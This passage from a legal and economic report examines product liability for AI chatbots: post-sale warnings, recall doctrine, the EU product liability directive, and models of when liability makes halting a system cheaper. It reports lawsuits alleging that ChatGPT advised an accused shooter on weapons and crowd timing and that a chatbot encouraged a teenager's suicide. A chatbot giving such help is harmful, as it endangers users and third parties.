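A continuing relationship with customers can also widen the duty to warn. Sellers don't normally have to tell past buyers about every safety improvement, but Medmarc reports that some courts have required it when the seller still dealt with the buyer, the market was small and notice cost almost nothing. A chatbot company meets all these conditions except the small market. In 2016, Judge Jesse Furman let a claim go ahead against the new General Motors, formed after the old company's bankruptcy, for failing to warn about an ignition switch in a car the old company had made. As Wilson Elser recounts, the new company had taken on warranty obligations to customers, and there was evidence that it knew about the defect.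 By the same reasoning, a company that buys a chatbot business might have to warn users about a danger that existed before the purchase.

### Warning people who don't use the system

Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI in May 2026 over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed her husband, Tiru Chabba, and one other person and wounded six. She accuses the company of designing a defective product and failing to warn the public about its risks, Claims Journal (2026) reports. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised Phoenix Ikner, the man accused of the shooting, on weapons, ammunition and where and when he would find the most people, according to Fortune (2026).

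OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. It argued that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI also argued, in a motion against three suits over the shooting, that chatbots aren't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime.

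Section 10 does little to help Joshi on this point. A general notice that ChatGPT might assist a gunman would hardly have protected anyone on the campus. A useful warning would have told the police about Ikner, not about a fault in ChatGPT. American law doesn't usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime unless there is a special relationship. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens a particular person may have to take steps to protect that person.

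OpenAI's argument that it couldn't have known is harder to make about the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, when Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI had flagged and banned her account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence, and its employees had discussed whether to call the police, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). British Columbia alleges in its own suit that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to call the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. OpenAI denies that it has a therapist's duty to warn, and says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. The company wants courts in British Columbia to hear the claims because the witnesses and records are there,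 according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026).

If courts did impose a duty to report dangerous users, it would mainly give AI companies a reason to watch conversations and call the police more often, and much less reason to change the system. Banning a user stops the system only for that person, and the ban may not last. Van Rootselaar got around hers by opening a second account. A duty that applied only to dangers the company had actually noticed could also make things worse, because the company could avoid it by not looking.

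### Why courts rarely require recalls

In a recall, a seller withdraws, repairs or replaces products already in users' hands. Under section 11 of the *Restatement (Third)*, a seller can be liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order issued under a statute or regulation specifically requires the recall, or if the seller undertakes one voluntarily. In either case, the injured person must also show that the seller failed to act reasonably in carrying out the recall.

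A chatbot company could fall into the second situation without noticing. Suppose it announces that it has withdrawn a dangerous model and replaces it on its website, but forgets the version in its phone app. An app user injured a week later could sue over the careless withdrawal, even if the company had no duty to withdraw the model.

Courts most often say that recalls are a job for government agencies. In *Ostendorf v. Clark Equipment Co.* (2003), a case about a forklift that tipped over, Kentucky's Supreme Court called recalls "properly the province of administrative agencies" and said that agencies have the resources to judge whether a recall is worthwhile. An agency can collect reports from the whole country and compare the injuries a recall would prevent with its cost, while a jury hears about one accident. In a footnote to *Jablonski*, the Illinois court relied on section 11 and noted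 that the state had imposed no duty to recall without a legal mandate or a voluntary undertaking.

Cost is another common reason for rejecting a duty to recall. According to the comments to section 11, manufacturers would face "incalculable costs" if every safety improvement obliged them to recall older models. A Georgia appeals court said in *Ford Motor Co. v. Reese* (2009) that finding and replacing mass-marketed products can be enormously expensive and that consumers would probably pay through higher prices. New York's highest court considered a duty to recall redundant in *Adams v. Genie Industries* (2010), because the plaintiff's reasons for wanting a recall were the same as the reasons given for why the company shouldn't have sold the lift at all.

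These reasons are weaker than one would expect from the number of cases. A duty to act reasonably wouldn't require a recall after every improvement, just as section 10 doesn't require a warning about every small risk. The redundancy argument works only for products that were defective when sold. It doesn't apply to a person injured by a product whose design was reasonable at first but became unreasonable once the maker learned more. Section 11 also creates an odd incentive to do nothing, because a company can be sued for carrying out a voluntary recall badly but not for failing to volunteer one.

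The rule isn't quite universal either. Bexis says there is no such claim as failure to recall and lists California among the states that reject it, but the California decision he relies on concerned a medicine that a federal agency already regulated. California's standard jury instructions cover negligent failure to recall or retrofit a product, drawing on appeals court decisions about industrial machinery. The coordinated ChatGPT cases are in California, so the families may be able to make a claim that would fail in Kentucky.

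### What the recall agencies can reach

A carmaker that decides one of its models has a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days, notify the owners and fix the cars free of charge. Dealers can't sell new cars covered by the recall until they have been repaired. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall, but carmakers usually agree to one before NHTSA orders it.

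A software update can count as a recall. In October 2021, NHTSA asked Tesla why it had sent out an update that helped its Autopilot driving system detect emergency vehicles without filing a recall notice. The agency said a carmaker must file one whenever an update fixes a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and fixed them with an over-the-air update. A few months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has objected to calling such updates recalls, but the classification has legal consequences, including deadlines, notices to owners and a public record that NHTSA can check.

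The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates most household goods. A company must tell the CPSC within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests its product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. After a hearing, the commission can order the company to stop distributing the product, notify the public, and provide a repair, replacement or refund. In practice, it negotiates most recalls. Its powers cover an "article" sold for consumers' use, which plainly includes a talking toy with a chatbot inside but probably not a chatbot on a website.

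No American agency has a general power to recall an AI model. NHTSA can act when the model drives a car, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can act when it is part of a medical device. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, but it used export controls. The Federal Trade Commission can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, and has made companies delete algorithms built on improperly obtained data, but it has to prove a violation or reach a settlement each time.

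A government that wants to halt a general-purpose chatbot usually has to ask a court. Florida's attorney general has asked one to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without safeguards overseen by third parties, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The Kentucky court stayed out of recalls mainly to leave the decision to an agency. That reason hardly applies to chatbots, because no such agency exists and a court that stayed out would leave the decision to the company.

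### The argument from continuing supply

The rule against recall duties protects a seller from claims about products it has already handed over, but not from claims about later sales. If a carmaker discovers a brake fault in March and keeps selling cars with that fault in April, someone injured in a car sold in April can sue over that sale, even though the company had no common-law duty to recall the cars it sold in February.

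A hosted AI system looks more like the April cars, because the provider supplies it again each time someone uses it. If the provider knows the system is defective, it is continuing to supply a defective product rather than merely failing to recall one. A rule that excuses failures to recall should therefore give the provider little protection. Each part of this argument is open to challenge.

The provider supplies the system with each use, since its computers run the model for every message. Many business customers pay by the amount of text the model processes. Under the *Restatement*, distribution includes not only sales but also renting products out and giving them away to promote a business, which would probably cover a free chatbot if the chatbot is a product. Car rental is a close comparison. A rental firm that learns a car's brakes are failing can't rent it out again and then defend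 itself by saying it has no duty to recall cars.

The claim that supplying a defective system is an act also seems right, since the company runs the model and often charges for it. It is harder to show that the company *knows* the system is defective. After a dozen messages, it knows only that there may be a danger. Even a proven danger doesn't make a design defective if a court finds that the design's benefits outweigh its risks and no reasonable alternative exists. But the injured person can win compensation without proving actual knowledge, because strict liability doesn't require it and negligence also covers what a careful company would have found out.

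The conclusion faces a more serious obstacle, because courts have sometimes been reluctant to hold companies liable for continuing to sell a product, as well as for failing to recall it. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a child had suffered severe brain damage from Reye's syndrome after taking aspirin. California's Supreme Court held that the manufacturer couldn't be liable for failing to withdraw children's aspirin from the market, even though the company had still been selling it. The court relied heavily on the FDA, which had reviewed the evidence, called for more studies and concluded that warnings were enough in the meantime. No agency has made a similar judgement about ChatGPT. A court could still cite *Ramirez* to reject a demand that OpenAI close the whole service, but it would find the case harder to apply to a claim that OpenAI should have turned off one feature.

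The worry about safety improvements also arises if every conversation is a new distribution, because a provider that releases a safer model might be supplying a defective one the next day to everyone still using the old version. Businesses that have built software around the old version may need months to move. The risk-utility test can account for this by counting the cost of an abrupt change as part of the cost of the alternative design. A provider would then have to justify the transition period, which would be easier for a slightly worse model than for one that was encouraging suicide.

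A provider could respond that a subscription is a single continuing sale, so that the court should judge the product as it stood when the customer signed up. Suppose a user subscribes in January, the company finds a feasible safer design in March and doesn't adopt it, and the chatbot injures the user in May. Assume that the original design was reasonable in January. The company's position then depends on how the court describes the arrangement:

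| How the court sees the chatbot | What it examines | Does the rule against recall duties help the company? |
|---|---|---|
| A new supply with each use | The design supplied in May | No |
| A single sale in January | The design sold in January, and any later failure to warn | Yes |
| A new sale with each monthly payment | The design sold at the latest renewal | Only until the next payment |
| A service | The company's care in May | Very little |

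The idea of a single sale fits a hosted chatbot poorly. Most subscriptions renew every month, so even a court that accepted the idea could find a new sale in April, after the company had discovered the safer design. A customer who had paid for a full year would be in a weaker position. The provider also changes the system during the subscription, often without asking the customer, and it can hardly claim to have sold a finished product in January if it replaced the model in February.

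Providers more often argue that the chatbot is a service. If a court agrees, the injured person loses strict liability, and sections 10 and 11 no longer apply directly because they are rules for product sellers. The company is then like a fairground operator who notices a loose bolt on a ride but keeps the ride running. Someone injured afterwards can sue over the decision to keep it running, rather than over a failure to recall the ride. The company can still argue that it owed the user no duty of care, or that it behaved reasonably while it investigated. But OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a "software based service" would do little to bring the company under the rule against recall duties, and may even make that rule less likely to apply.

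No American appeals court appears to have decided how these rules apply to a hosted chatbot. The argument from continuing supply seems sound for injuries that happen after the company has found a specific danger and a feasible way to reduce it. Under that argument, a company that keeps supplying the chatbot has to answer for those injuries under the ordinary rules on defects and negligence, but it has no duty to stop and may decide that paying for the injuries is cheaper.

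### Open-weight models

When someone runs a downloaded copy of an open-weight model at home, the company that released the model isn't supplying it again. The copy is like a car already sold, and the rule against recall duties fits it well, especially since the company couldn't retrieve the copy even if a court ordered it to. But if the company leaves the model on its download page after learning of a defect, each later download is a new distribution, which gives the company a legal reason to take the page down.

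For existing copies, the most the law can usefully require is a warning. Even that duty may be weak, because the company often doesn't know who downloaded the model, and many people use modified copies passed on by others. Medmarc notes that a post-sale duty may not arise at all if the seller has no records identifying its customers, so a company that records less about who downloads its models may have to do less when it finds a danger. A court could require a public notice, which costs little, but the notice might attract people who want to misuse the model.

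Many people use open-weight models through other companies that host them. Those hosts can switch the model off, and the argument from continuing supply applies to them much as it does to OpenAI. A maker that discovers a danger can't stop the model on its own, but it could warn a few large hosts, which might then stop supplying the model to a large share of its users.

### The European Union's directive

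In Europe, legislation has settled much of what American courts are still deciding. The European Union adopted Directive 2024/2853 in October 2024 to replace product liability rules from 1985. The directive extends the definition of a product to software, including AI, as Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) describes. Its recitals, the explanatory passages at the start, make clear that software is a product whether it runs on the user's device or over the internet as a service. A provider therefore can't avoid the directive by calling a hosted chatbot a service. The recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, so European companies may still argue that a chatbot's words aren't part of the product.

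Manufacturers are liable for defective products without proof of fault, including for defects that arise while the product is still under their control. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a failure to provide security or software updates. Normally a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. It can't use that defence if the defect comes from its own software, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, and was within its control. In the example of the January subscriber, if the chatbot needed a safety update by May, the company couldn't defend itself by showing that the design had been safe in January.

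The directive also limits the development risk defence, which protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product, that knowledge includes whatever becomes available while it has control. A provider that hosts its system can therefore use the defence for injuries before anyone could have found the danger, but not for injuries after a study has revealed it. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that countries can depart from the defence, and that Finland will continue to exclude it altogether.

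Several other provisions would help someone injured by a chatbot. Compensation covers medically recognised psychological harm. A court can presume a product is defective if it causes damage through an "obvious malfunction" during foreseeable use, much as in Geistfeld's argument about driverless cars. A court can also presume a defect if proving it is excessively difficult for technical reasons and the injured person shows that it is likely. As Freeman and colleagues explain, the directive requires companies to disclose evidence, which matters more in Europe than in the United States because many European courts have given injured people little access to a company's records.

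Like American tort law, the directive makes companies pay for harm but doesn't require them to halt a system or even update it. Courts can consider a recall when deciding whether a product is defective, so recalling a product may count against the company. Under the EU's separate AI Act, however, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply. The United States has no equivalent power.

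The new liability rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and the EU hasn't postponed them. By August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished passing the national laws implementing the directive, according to Reed Smith. Twelve of the other 24 member states had draft legislation. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were furthest ahead and were expected to adopt theirs in the autumn. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. A directive doesn't directly create duties between private parties, so an injured person in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the older national law until parliament passes the new one.

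The 1985 rules continue to cover products placed on the market before 9 December 2026, when the new directive starts to apply, so a company could argue that they cover a chatbot launched in 2024. But under the new directive's recitals, a substantial modification through a software update counts as placing the product on the market again. Replacing the underlying model would probably qualify, while a small change to a filter might not. A company that leaves an old model running could therefore stay under the older rules for longer than one that replaces it with a safer model.

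## When liability makes halting the cheaper choice

American law rarely requires a company to halt an AI system, but it affects how much the company pays if it continues or stops. Ben-Shahar showed that stopping can cost more than continuing when a product has already hurt many people who haven't yet connected their injuries with it, even though continuing causes more injuries.

### Ben-Shahar's model

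The manufacturer in the model has privately learned of a possible danger and must either recall the product or keep selling it until the truth becomes public. It believes the product is defective with probability *q*, and no court can later verify what it knew.

If everyone could see which injuries the product had caused, the manufacturer would owe the same amount for past harm whatever it did next, so past harm wouldn't affect its choice. It would weigh the profit from further sales against the harm they would cause, which is what society would want. For this reason Ben-Shahar rejects the common complaint that manufacturers delay recalls out of greed. Profit is a legitimate reason to keep selling, because customers are paying for something they value.

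Liability can discourage a recall when injuries have several possible causes. Merck's painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, but so does a bad diet. An estimate that Ben-Shahar cites put deaths from Vioxx in the thousands at most, while about 950,000 Americans had heart attacks each year. He assumes that without a recall, the manufacturer pays for only a fraction π of the injuries its customers suffer. He also assumes that after a recall, all the injured customers sue and win, because they and the courts treat the recall as an admission.

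Let *V* be the profit from further sales and *H* the harm that customers would suffer from those sales if the product is defective. Let α be past sales as a multiple of further sales. The manufacturer then compares two amounts:

- If it continues, it expects *V* − *q*π(1 + α)*H*, because it earns the profit but pays for a fraction of both past and future injuries.
- If it recalls the product, it expects −*q*α*H*, because it earns nothing and pays for all the past injuries.

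A recall is better for the manufacturer only if *V* < *qH*[π − α(1 − π)]. A recall is worthwhile for society whenever *V* < *qH*π. The manufacturer's threshold is lower if it has any past sales, so it forgoes some recalls it should make.

The gap widens with time. If π is 0.5, the term in square brackets is 0.5 for a new product. It falls to 0.25 when past sales are half of future sales, and to zero when the two are equal. From then on, the manufacturer wouldn't recall the product even if the product earned nothing.

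California's Supreme Court suggested in 1974 that a manufacturer has more reason to fix a product the longer it has been on sale, because its exposure to liability keeps growing. The legal scholar James Henderson argued the opposite in 1983. Ben-Shahar sides with Henderson, but his argument depends on a recall increasing what the manufacturer owes for past harm. The increase can be smaller than he assumes. If a recall prompts only some additional victims to come forward, the manufacturer is still too reluctant to recall the product, but less so.

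### Vioxx and Baycol

Bayer withdrew its cholesterol drug Baycol in August 2001 after reports of a severe muscle disease, including deaths. Ben-Shahar writes that nobody had sued before the recall, although the label already warned of the risk, and that close to 15,000 suits followed within a year. PharmaTimes' *Bayer sees $1.1bn in Baycol payouts* (2005) gives a total of 14,700 by May 2005. Either nearly all the suits came in the first year or Ben-Shahar's figure is too high.

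Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. A study submitted to the FDA in June 2000 found more heart attacks in patients taking Vioxx than in those taking an older painkiller, and the agency had this finding added to the label in April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after a new trial found a higher risk of heart attack and stroke beginning after 18 months of treatment. Ben-Shahar describes a "thin trickle" of lawsuits before the withdrawal and rapid growth afterwards.

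The later counts come from Merck (2004), FDAnews' *Vioxx Recall Takes Toll on Merck Earnings*, and Merck's settlement announcement, which Bexis (2007) reproduced. A plaintiff group can include a victim's relatives as well as the victim.

| Date | Vioxx suits | Plaintiff groups |
|---|---:|---:|
| 31 October 2004 | about 375 | about 1,000 |
| 31 December 2004 | about 575 | about 1,400 |
| 30 September 2007 | about 26,600 | about 47,000 |

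These numbers don't prove that the withdrawal caused the suits. Merck announced it together with the trial results, which would have interested lawyers even if Merck had kept selling the drug. *The (Legal) Pains of Vioxx* (Ben-Shahar, 2006) compares Vioxx with Celebrex, a similar painkiller that stayed on the market, and again concludes that heavy liability encourages manufacturers to leave defective products on sale. But one drug can also attract more suits than another because it is more dangerous. Baycol is somewhat better evidence, since a printed warning had produced no suits.

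Many of the people who sued were never paid. By May 2005, Bayer had settled almost 3,000 Baycol cases, about a fifth of the total, for $1.13 billion. Plaintiffs dropped many of the others, and courts dismissed more. Pink Sheet's *Bayer's Baycol Settlements Coming At Quicker Pace; 785 Suits Settled So Far* reports that 4,800 of the 8,800 suits then pending came from a single law firm, and that Bayer was settling only with patients who had the severe form of the disease. When Merck agreed in November 2007 to pay $4.85 billion, it had won twelve jury verdicts and lost five. Ben-Shahar's assumption that every injured customer collects after a recall is therefore much too strong.

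However, a company has to decide before it knows any of this, and it may overestimate its liability. Merrill Lynch estimated that Vioxx could cost Merck as much as $17.6 billion in liability, according to KFF Health News' *AP/South Florida Sun-Sentinel Examines Potential Impact of Vioxx Lawsuits for Merck*. Rotthoff (2007), in *Product Liability Litigation*, calculated that Merck's market value fell by $26.8 billion on the day of the withdrawal. He put the lost profits from Vioxx at about $11.5 billion and the after-tax cost of the withdrawal at about $0.6 billion. That leaves about $14.7 billion of the fall, mostly due to expected litigation. The settlement and the $1.9 billion Merck set aside for its legal defence came to less than half that amount.

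Withdrawing Vioxx also helped Merck predict how many claims it would face, a benefit the model leaves out. Injured people have a limited time to sue, and publicity about a danger makes it harder for them to say later that they didn't know about it. According to Fortune's *Merck's $4.8 billion Vioxx settlement* (2007), Merck waited to work out a settlement until the time limits had, by its calculations, expired in 42 states. By then it had a good idea of how many claims it would ever face. A halt can therefore make the total easier to predict, even if it prompts many claims.

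Merck is also an odd example of a company afraid to recall its product, since it voluntarily withdrew Vioxx. Its chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, said the company believed it could have kept selling the drug with a new label, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*. Vioxx had been on sale for more than five years and was bringing in $2.5 billion a year. Under the model, so much past harm should have made Merck very reluctant to withdraw it. The strength of the new evidence may explain why it did.

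### A worked example

Suppose the chatbot company from the earlier sections expects to earn $40 million from running its system for another year. It estimates a 30 percent chance that the system is defective. Users have already suffered $400 million in injuries that a court might blame on the system. If the system is defective, running it for another year would cause a further $200 million in harm.

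Assume for now that if the company continues, it will become known whether the system is defective. The company then pays for all the harm if it is and nothing otherwise. Its expected liability is 30 percent of $600 million, or $180 million. Subtracting the $40 million profit leaves an expected net loss of $140 million.

If the company halts, it earns nothing and has no future harm to pay for. But the halt looks like an admission, and nobody may ever establish whether the system was at fault. If this gives the company a 50 percent chance of having to pay for the past injuries, halting costs it $200 million, and continuing is $60 million cheaper. If the profit is a fair measure of what the service is worth, society would be better off with a halt, which would prevent an expected $60 million of harm at a cost of $40 million in lost benefits.

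In general terms, let *P* be past harm, *F* future harm and *r* the chance of paying for past harm after a halt. Continuing gives the company *V* − *q*(*P* + *F*), and halting gives it −*rP*. The company therefore halts only if

*qF* − (*r* − *q*)*P* > *V*

*qF* is the expected cost of the future claims that a halt prevents, here $60 million. (*r* − *q*)*P* is the announcement effect in dollars, here 0.2 × $400 million, or $80 million. The left side is −$20 million, less than the $40 million profit, so the company keeps the system running. If past harm were only $50 million, the announcement effect would be $10 million and the left side $50 million, so the company would halt.

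In this version, *r* exceeds *q* only if courts make mistakes. Out of 100 cases, the company rightly pays in 30 because the system is defective, and wrongly pays in another 20 because it halted a sound system. Rules that keep a halt out of evidence are meant to reduce *r*. If halting made the company less likely to pay for past harm than continuing would, *r* would be smaller than *q* and past harm would become a reason to halt.

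The formula may also explain why Merck withdrew Vioxx. The more certain a company is that its system is defective, the less likely it is that courts will blame it wrongly. If the chance of a defect rises from 30 to 90 percent and courts' error rate for sound systems stays at two in seven, the announcement effect shrinks to about $11 million, the left side rises to about $169 million, and the company halts despite $400 million of past harm. A chatbot company that has received a dozen worrying messages from relatives is far less certain that its system is defective.

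### What heavier damages do

If courts triple damages for both past and future injuries, both terms on the left side triple, while the profit on the right stays at $40 million. Heavier damages therefore bring the company closer to halting if the left side is positive, and move it further away if the left side is negative.

| Past harm | Left side, ordinary damages | Left side, tripled damages | Decision under ordinary damages | Decision under tripled damages |
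|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | $150 million | Halt | Halt |
| $200 million | $20 million | $60 million | Continue | Halt |
| $300 million | $0 | $0 | Continue | Continue |
| $400 million | −$20 million | −$60 million | Continue | Continue |

The left side is zero when *P* equals *qF*/(*r* − *q*), which is $300 million here. Heavier liability encourages a halt when *P* is below that amount and discourages one when *P* is above it.

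Ben-Shahar concludes more broadly that raising the amount or frequency of liability "would only exacerbate the distortion". That is true if the increase falls mainly on companies that have issued a recall. But if damages rise equally for every company, his formula produces the same split as the table. As long as the term in square brackets is positive, multiplying *H* makes a recall more likely. His argument therefore shows only that heavier liability delays recalls once enough past harm has built up.

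A company moves down the table as injuries accumulate. Suppose they add up at $20 million a month. During the first five months, the company would halt under ordinary damages. Between the fifth and fifteenth months, it would continue under ordinary damages, but heavy enough damages could make it halt. After fifteen months, heavier damages only strengthen its incentive to continue. A company that waits a little longer for better evidence will therefore find it harder to choose to halt the next time it decides, unless that evidence is strong.

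This also makes it less helpful that AI systems are easy to switch off. A company might be able to remove the danger by disabling one feature that earns $2 million a year, but if the left side is −$20 million, even that halt isn't worth it to the company. Cheap, narrow halts are therefore less help to a company worried about what the halt would reveal than to one with little past harm to answer for.

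### If the truth might never come out

Courts may seem unlikely to blame a sound system often, so suppose they never do. Then a company that halts pays for past harm only if the system was defective, and *r* equals *q*. Suppose also that if the company continues with a defective system, outsiders discover the defect only half the time. This is closer to Ben-Shahar's original model, in which a recall raises the chance of paying for harm from a defective product from π to certainty.

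With $400 million of past harm, halting costs the company 30 percent of that, or $120 million. If it continues, its expected bill is half of $180 million, or $90 million, which the $40 million profit reduces to $50 million, so the company continues. Halting would be cheaper only if the chance of discovery were above about 89 percent.

Under these assumptions, the company also has no reason to investigate. Suppose a study could determine whether the system is defective. If it were defective, halting would cost the company $400 million, while continuing would cost half of $600 million minus the profit, or $260 million. The company would continue whatever the study found, so the study is worth nothing to it. The study is worth up to $28 million to society, because without it the best course is to halt and give up $40 million of benefits, and there is a 70 percent chance that the study would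 show halting to be unnecessary.

If outsiders were certain to discover any defect, the study would be worth the same $28 million to the company. Ben-Shahar derives the general result and uses it to argue against courts that had expected liability for newly discovered dangers to encourage safety research. He adds that a company with little reason to look for problems will receive its first warning later. By then it is liable for more past harm, which makes it more reluctant to act.

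These figures assume that the company's knowledge stays private and that it has enough money to pay damages. Punitive damages for knowingly continuing to run an unsafe system could make that choice much more expensive, but only if a court can establish what the company knew.

### Whether chat logs make discovery likelier

A chatbot leaves a transcript, whereas a heart attack leaves no record of whether a pill caused it. Courts have been willing to order companies to produce such transcripts. In a copyright case brought by newspapers, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025). According to the article, other chatbot makers are likely to face similar demands. Gross (2026), in *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI*, writes that a district judge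 upheld the order in January 2026. The law firm Anderson Kill concludes that litigants can obtain AI logs whenever they are relevant to a disputed issue. The OpenAI order, however, covered only one percent of the data and excluded temporary and deleted chats.

Logs can also help the company. OpenAI argues that a full reading of Adam Raine's conversations shows that ChatGPT didn't cause his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he described having had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Both uses of the logs should make halting more attractive, because logs raise the chance that outsiders discover a real defect if the company continues, and help a company with a sound system defend itself if it halts. In the last example, raising the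 chance of discovery from 50 to 90 percent would be just enough to make the company halt, since continuing would then cost it $122 million and halting $120 million.

But logs only help once somebody suspects the chatbot. A family that finds an alarming conversation on a dead relative's phone will suspect it immediately, but someone who followed slightly bad medical advice or gradually stopped seeing friends may never connect the harm to the chatbot. To detect that kind of harm, researchers have to compare large groups of people. Merck's controlled trials revealed the danger of Vioxx, and at least one of them went to a regulator years before the drug was withdrawn, but nobody has to run such trials for a chatbot.

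The company also has some control over how long the logs exist. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg Law that a company that cares about privacy shouldn't keep data longer than it needs. That is good advice, and a company worried about lawsuits has another reason to follow it. Discovery is probably more likely than with drugs when a conversation ends in a suicide or a crime, and less likely when the harm is spread thinly over many users.

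### Buying products back and warning users

Ben-Shahar mainly considers whether a manufacturer keeps selling, while Spier considers what it does about the products customers already own. In her model, the manufacturer learns how dangerous its products are after selling them, and can pay to contact customers and offer to buy the products back.

Suppose a million people own a heater that will cause each of them $100 of injuries on average, and the values they place on it are spread evenly from $0 to $200. Anyone who values it at less than $100 should stop using it. Under strict liability, though, customers expect full compensation for their injuries, so they return the heater only if the company offers more than it is worth to them.

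The company saves the most money by offering $50. A quarter of the owners accept, and it saves $50 on each of them, or $12.5 million. If it offered $100, half would accept, but the company would save nothing. So 250,000 people who value the heater at between $50 and $100 keep using it when they should stop. If contacting customers cost $15 million, the company wouldn't make an offer at all, even though the $50 offer would have produced $18.75 million of benefits for the company and its customers together. Spier proves more generally that under strict liability, companies offer too little and make too few offers.

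In her model, a post-sale duty to warn works better. The company is liable only if it failed to give a warning that was worth its cost. Warned customers bear the cost of their own injuries, so they stop using the heater if it is worth less than $100 to them. To apply the rule accurately, a court would have to know how dangerous the product was, how much customers valued it and what a warning would have cost. She calls these "heroic assumptions" and regards strict liability as a possible second best. Both rules do better than no liability, under which the company would never warn anyone.

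Her model leaves out past harm and the lawsuits that an announcement can attract. A warning could also attract lawsuits, though probably fewer than a recall would. Ben-Shahar thinks warnings usually affect liability less than recalls do, and the label on Baycol is consistent with that.

Some customers ignore even a generous offer. When the kitchen shop Williams-Sonoma recalled nearly 1,000 gas grills in 2000, it offered a full refund of $200 plus a $50 gift certificate, and customers returned all but two. After fumes from its heaters had killed almost forty people, BernzOMatic offered $250 for each heater, which had cost $35, but Spier cites an estimate that more than 7,000 of the 40,000 were still in use.

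Hua (2011), in *Product Recall and Liability*, asks whether the law should protect people who ignore a recall. If they can still claim in full, a recall doesn't reduce what the company owes them, so it may recall too rarely or pay too little towards the cost of returning the product. If they lose their claims, more of them return the product, but the company can also become less willing to recall, presumably because each return costs it money. Hua finds that removing their claims may or may not lead to more recalls, and also considers a compromise that reduces the company's liability without ending it.

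### What changes when nobody has to return anything

When the provider of a hosted AI system switches off a feature, every user loses it, including those who would have ignored a recall letter. The question of how to treat people who ignore recalls therefore hardly arises for hosted systems, but it remains important for open-weight models. If the maker of an open-weight model publishes a warning but still has to pay in full for injuries from copies that remain in use, the warning saves it money only if many users stop running theirs.

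Spier's problem of low buyback offers also disappears, because the provider doesn't need its users' agreement to stop. If anything, the provider might stop too readily. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 for a service worth $150 to them, with expected injuries of $100. Under strict liability, the provider saves $80 by cutting the subscriber off, even though the subscriber would be better off keeping the service and bearing the risk. With a free chatbot, the provider's profit may be an even poorer measure of what users would lose.

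The announcement effect still applies, because it doesn't depend on anyone returning a product. But a hosted provider, unlike Merck, can halt quietly by retraining the model, shortening conversations or bringing back an earlier version without telling anyone why. If few victims noticed, the chance of paying for past harm might fall from 50 percent to 20 percent. In the worked example with $400 million of past harm, the left side would rise from −$20 million to $100 million, and the company would halt.

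A company that quietly halts a system protects future users, but past victims may never learn what hurt them. The company may also breach a duty to warn if they could still act on the information. The halt stays secret only until somebody sues, when the engineers' messages about why they changed the model would be among the first things a plaintiff's lawyer asked to see.

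## How a halt can be used against the company in court

In the worked example, the company had a 50 percent chance of paying for past injuries if it halted its chatbot and 30 percent if it kept it running, because a halt looks like an admission. The effect at trial depends partly on whether the jury hears about the halt. Federal courts usually don't allow a halt to be used as evidence of fault, while California courts often do.

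### The federal rule

Suppose a customer falls on a loose step in a shop, and the owner replaces the step the next day. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the customer can't use the replacement to prove that the owner was careless. The rule covers subsequent remedial measures, meaning changes that would have made an earlier injury less likely. A plaintiff can't use them to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. Disabling a chatbot's memory after a user is harmed would normally count as a subsequent remedial measure.

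The drafting committee's notes, printed with the US Code's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2010), give two reasons for the rule. The first is that a repair doesn't prove fault, since people also make repairs after pure accidents. The committee conceded that this reason wasn't enough, because a repair is still some evidence of fault. It relied more on the second reason, the worry that people will put off repairs if victims can use those repairs as evidence against them in court.

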